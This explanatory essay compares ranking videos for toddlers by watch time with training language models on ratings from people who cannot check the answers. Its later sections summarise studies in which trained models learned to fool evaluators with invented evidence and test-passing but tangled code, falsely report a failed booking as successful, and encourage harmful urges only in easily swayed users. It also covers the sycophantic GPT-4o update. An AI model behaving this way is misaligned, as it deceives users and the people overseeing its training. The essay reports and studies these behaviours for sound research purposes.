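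Surveys could provide a more direct signal. On 17 March 2026, YouTube began asking some viewers whether a video felt like "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI-generated content. According to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026), the answers range from "not at all" to "extremely". Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026) describes the survey as a third layer of detection, and Notebookcheck identifies the other two as automated and human review. Notebookcheck also notes that some viewers can't recognize AI-generated video and that fans may hesitate to flag a favorite channel. Some users suspect that Google wants the answers to train better video generators.

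Even when a parent answers instead of the toddler, the survey measures how a video seems to have been made rather than what a child gets out of it. A badly made toy commercial filmed by a person could get a perfect score. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that creators who never appear on camera already complain that YouTube's campaign against AI slop penalizes their human-made videos. Many good cartoons for toddlers have no human host either.

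A better survey would ask parents about things they can know. When a timer ends, the app could ask whether the parent got the time she needed and whether stopping was difficult. The next day, it could ask whether the child had mentioned or sung anything from the video. It would not ask whether the child was learning, because adults tend to judge that by how still a child sits.

A platform needs roughly 400 survey answers to estimate the share of satisfied parents to within about five percentage points. If one parent in 100 responds, it has to ask 40,000, which is easy for a hit nursery rhyme but impossible for a video with 5,000 views. Surveys could therefore correct the ranking of popular videos or whole channels, but not of most individual videos.

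Some campaigners want to give parents a simpler choice, a switch that blocks AI-generated videos. Fairplay asked YouTube for one that is on by default, among other changes, in an April 2026 letter signed by 230 experts and organizations. The switch would need reliable labels, but YouTube requires creators to disclose AI-generated content that "seems realistic", according to LA School Report. That rule seems to leave out many cartoons.

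### Ignoring the behavior

A platform could also improve its data by not counting autoplayed minutes. If YouTube did this, the hour on the sofa would contribute five minutes, all from the nursery rhyme that the child tapped. The rule would be easy to apply, since a platform can record whether a tap or the player started a video. It would lose some information, because the child did watch 32 of the autoplayed minutes.

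Creators could get around the rule by making longer videos. A creator who joins 20 songs into an hour-long compilation needs only one tap to get an hour of credit, even though the songs follow one another as they would under autoplay. Many of the videos that toddlers watch are already compilations. The platform could respond by crediting only the first few minutes after each tap, but that would make taps more valuable and increase the incentive to use misleading thumbnails, which led YouTube to move away from clicks.

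A stricter option is to ignore all viewing behavior when ranking videos for the youngest children. The platform would then need another way to order them, such as experts' ratings, parents' approvals or chance. It would also have to know when a toddler is watching, which it often can't tell when the child uses a parent's account. It could avoid this problem by applying the rule to certain videos, whoever is watching. Made for Kids videos would be the obvious place to start, since they made up about three-quarters of the different videos the two-year-olds had watched.

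European regulators moved in this direction in July 2025, when the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025), the guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission will use them as a benchmark for whether platforms comply with the law. Micro and small enterprises are exempt.

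The European Commission (2025) asks platforms to turn autoplay off by default for minors. It also says minors shouldn't be exposed to features that are aimed mainly at engagement and may lead to overuse, such as videos that start automatically. It says recommender systems should use "implicit engagement-based signals", such as viewing time and click-through rates, only after the platform has assessed whether this is in the child's best interests. They should prioritize explicit signals, such as surveys, reports and topics the user has deliberately selected.

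These rules suit a 12-year-old, who can pick topics and press "not interested", much better than a two-year-old. Toddlers produce almost nothing but implicit signals, so a platform that followed the guidelines closely would have very little left to rank videos with. The Commission asks platforms to consult guardians when they test recommender systems, but it defines explicit signals as feedback from users and doesn't say whether a parent's answers count as the child's.

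The guidelines also do little for a toddler who watches on her mother's account. They may do more for a toddler who watches without an account. Any unregistered user could be a child, so the Commission wants platforms to give all of them the most protective settings.

### What curation leaves out

Most of these alternatives give adults more say over what toddlers watch, and adults can be wrong about what a child needs. David Kleeman, who has worked in children's media for more than 35 years, makes this case in *Leave room for the kid!* (2025). He argues that a video can serve a child's particular interest or curiosity without matching any of YouTube's marks of quality, and that most parents have seen their child latch onto something that looked problematic but clearly met some need.

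Quality labels also reflect their makers' values. In its principles, YouTube favors videos that show a wide range of people and places, and classes unboxing videos that encourage excessive buying as low quality. Many parents would agree with these judgments about what childhood should be like, but some would not. A parent who sees her son laughing at a video of plastic eggs might reasonably think his enjoyment is worth more than a lesson about sharing.

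Videos can also easily meet the criteria for a label in superficial ways. One AI-generated video that Radesky showed combined the alphabet, animals and the Olympics, apparently to look educational and match popular topics. YouTube's rule against deceptively educational videos is meant to catch this, but someone has to notice that the lesson has no substance. It is much harder to fake results on a test of whether children learned anything than to meet a checklist of what appears on screen.

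Curation could remove every video on some subjects. Keeping the best tenth of a million videos leaves 100,000, far more than any toddler could watch. But if a small language has only five videos about diggers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the chance that none is kept is 59% (0.9⁵). A platform could reduce this problem by selecting the best videos within each language and subject.

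Children could still choose among the videos that remain. In the model, if the platform ranked the 100,000 best-rated videos by toddlers' engagement, the top one would have an expected value of about +0.4, less than half that of a random pick from the same group. If the platform showed a child eight of them at random and she watched the one that appealed to her most, the expected value would be about +0.7, only a little less than that of a random pick. If nothing played until she tapped, and the thumbnails changed places each time, a child who kept finding and tapping the one with the digger would also give the platform good evidence of what she likes.

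## AI models trained on ratings from people who cannot check the answers

Chatbot developers have a similar problem to video platforms with toddlers in their audience, because they train language models partly on the approval of people who can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. Training needs far more ratings than people can give, so developers build a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would approve of. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

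In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want (such as a correct answer), what people approve of when they have limited time, and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. The same distinction applies to a toddler's feed, where the value of a video's content differs from the child's behavior, and both differ from the recommender's prediction of that behavior. In both cases, developers optimize a system using the reactions of people who can't properly assess what they are reacting to.

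The toddler's problem applies only partly to people who rate a language model's answers. A rater presses a button on purpose, so her ratings include nothing like the toddler's 55 minutes of autoplayed video. But she may not understand enough to judge well. Her position is also worse in one way, because a recommender picks from existing videos while a language model writes new answers. Training can therefore produce misleading answers that nobody had written before.

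### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs within ten. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

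For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of this kind of answer. For the programs, they rewarded passing each program's two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
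|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests, so the evaluators weren't getting lazy. After RLHF, the first model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the second wrote tangled programs that still passed the students' tests. As a check, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their mistakes fooled the evaluators far less often.

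With the second reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Random guessing would give 50%, so their approval had become a slightly worse guide than chance to whether an answer was correct. In the simple model, a toddler's watch time is also a worse guide than chance to a video's value when flashier videos are worse.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading, so nobody could finish one in three minutes. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results are good evidence that RLHF can have this effect, but weak evidence of how often it does.

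### A few users who are easy to sway

Chatbot companies can also train their models on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using a second language model to play the users. They took a model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated feedback.

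In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some simulated users were easy to sway and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to sway, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else.

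This problem is hard to notice from outside. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it too. Reviewers could likewise miss the harm from a personalized recommender that works well for nearly every account but badly for the few that two-year-olds use.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither fully worked. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

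All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward bad advice, but not how many real users do. A milder case involving real users soon followed.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. It validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

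Before OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

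This is the company's own early account, and the company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, the episode resembles a platform trusting watch time over a parent's impression that a video is bad for her child. A large amount of data favored the new version, while a few people who understood the product had doubts they couldn't quantify.

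Experiments support OpenAI's view that people's immediate ratings can favor flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report on 2,405 American participants. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to the team's 2025 preprint. The effect held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI, so it wasn't limited to a few obviously gullible people.

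### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

More recent work suggests that human ratings are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured whether people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that aims to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was reasonable, because people liked agreement when the user was right.

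The results depended heavily on who rated the answers and how. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer who wants better ratings can therefore recruit different adults or give them different instructions, but a video platform can't select two-year-olds who are better judges of videos.

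Some deference also comes from earlier in training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, taken before and after the later stages of training. Even the versions that had only learned to predict text shifted their answers toward a claim in the question, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor. But the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objected came mostly from later training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause of this tendency either.

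A small bias in the ratings can still matter because training magnifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this process and proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with the user, while otherwise keeping the result as close as possible to that of uncorrected training. Like adjusting watch time for flicker, the correction works only on an error that somebody has already identified.

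### What adult raters can do

An adult rating an AI model's answer usually has a settled aim. Someone who asks for a working program wants one before, during and after the rating, so the rating is right or wrong depending on whether the program works. A toddler watching videos rarely has such an aim.

Adults' preferences between particular answers are less settled than this suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of the time, and many defended the rejected answer by praising its details. Even random changes in preference weaken the training signal. When Wu randomly reversed labels in training data, the gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved once between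 a sixth and a third of the labels were reversed. With half of them reversed, the reward model picked answers no better than chance. Wu also argues that wording and context push people's choices in consistent directions, which more ratings wouldn't average out.

Adults also judge better when they have time and help. In the passage task, raters with three minutes were easy to fool, but groups of three to five similar people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. More time isn't always enough, since the second reward model in that experiment had learned from raters without a time limit, and training on it still produced misleading answers.

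Researchers are also developing ways to help raters, such as breaking a task into smaller parts, having a model point out flaws in an answer, or having two models debate it. These methods all require a rater who can follow an explanation and change her mind. A two-year-old can't read a critique of the egg video, and if she spends longer on the video, that only increases its watch time.

Adults can also find out later that an answer misled them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this to improve training. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. A language model played the raters during training, but 200 people then tried the chatbots.

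| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so a company that measured only that would have considered the chatbots equally good. The method works well here because each shopper had a clear requirement and quickly learned whether the product met it. A toddler who spends a month watching egg videos never learns which words she might have picked up from something else. Her parent might notice, so any rating in hindsight would have to come from the parent.

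Finally, adults can complain or leave, but only if they notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

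A toddler is nearly always in the same position as that last group. She can cry or walk away when a video bores or frightens her, but she can't object that it taught her nothing. Methods that help the judge can therefore do little for her, and someone else, such as parents or experts, has to judge the videos instead.

### Whether toddlers are too extreme a case

For everyday questions, toddlers mostly seem a poor guide to the people who rate chatbots. Most of these raters know what they asked for, can often check the answer, and have only a slight preference, on average, for answers that agree with them. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe, for example, can cook it and see how it turns out. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share that risked distorting people's judgment changed little.

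The counterargument is that competence is a matter of degree and depends on the task. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was actually correct. In the simple model, the correlation was 0.77 for the competent chooser and −0.14 for the toddler, so these skilled adults, who could run the code, fell between the two. The people who judged answers about passages went from better than chance to worse than chance, although their ability was the same and only the answers had changed.

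Ratings could become a similarly poor measure of AI models' answers as people give models harder work. A user can tell whether a joke is funny, but probably not whether a long legal analysis is sound, so she may judge the analysis by its confident tone and tidy layout, much as a toddler judges a video by its bright colors. Unlike toddlers, who get better at judging videos every year, raters may get worse at judging models as the answers grow more complex.

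The problem is also easier to overlook with adults. A two-year-old is obviously a poor judge of educational videos, but an adult rater's age doesn't show when a task is too hard for them. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be fooled in the same way as raters.

An adult can always judge a video better than a toddler can, though the adult may be too busy to watch it. For the hardest questions people ask AI, there may be no more competent judge, and developers would need checks that don't depend on anyone's impression. Programs are easier to check because a developer can run a full set of tests instead of the two simplest ones, but few other kinds of answers come with such tests.
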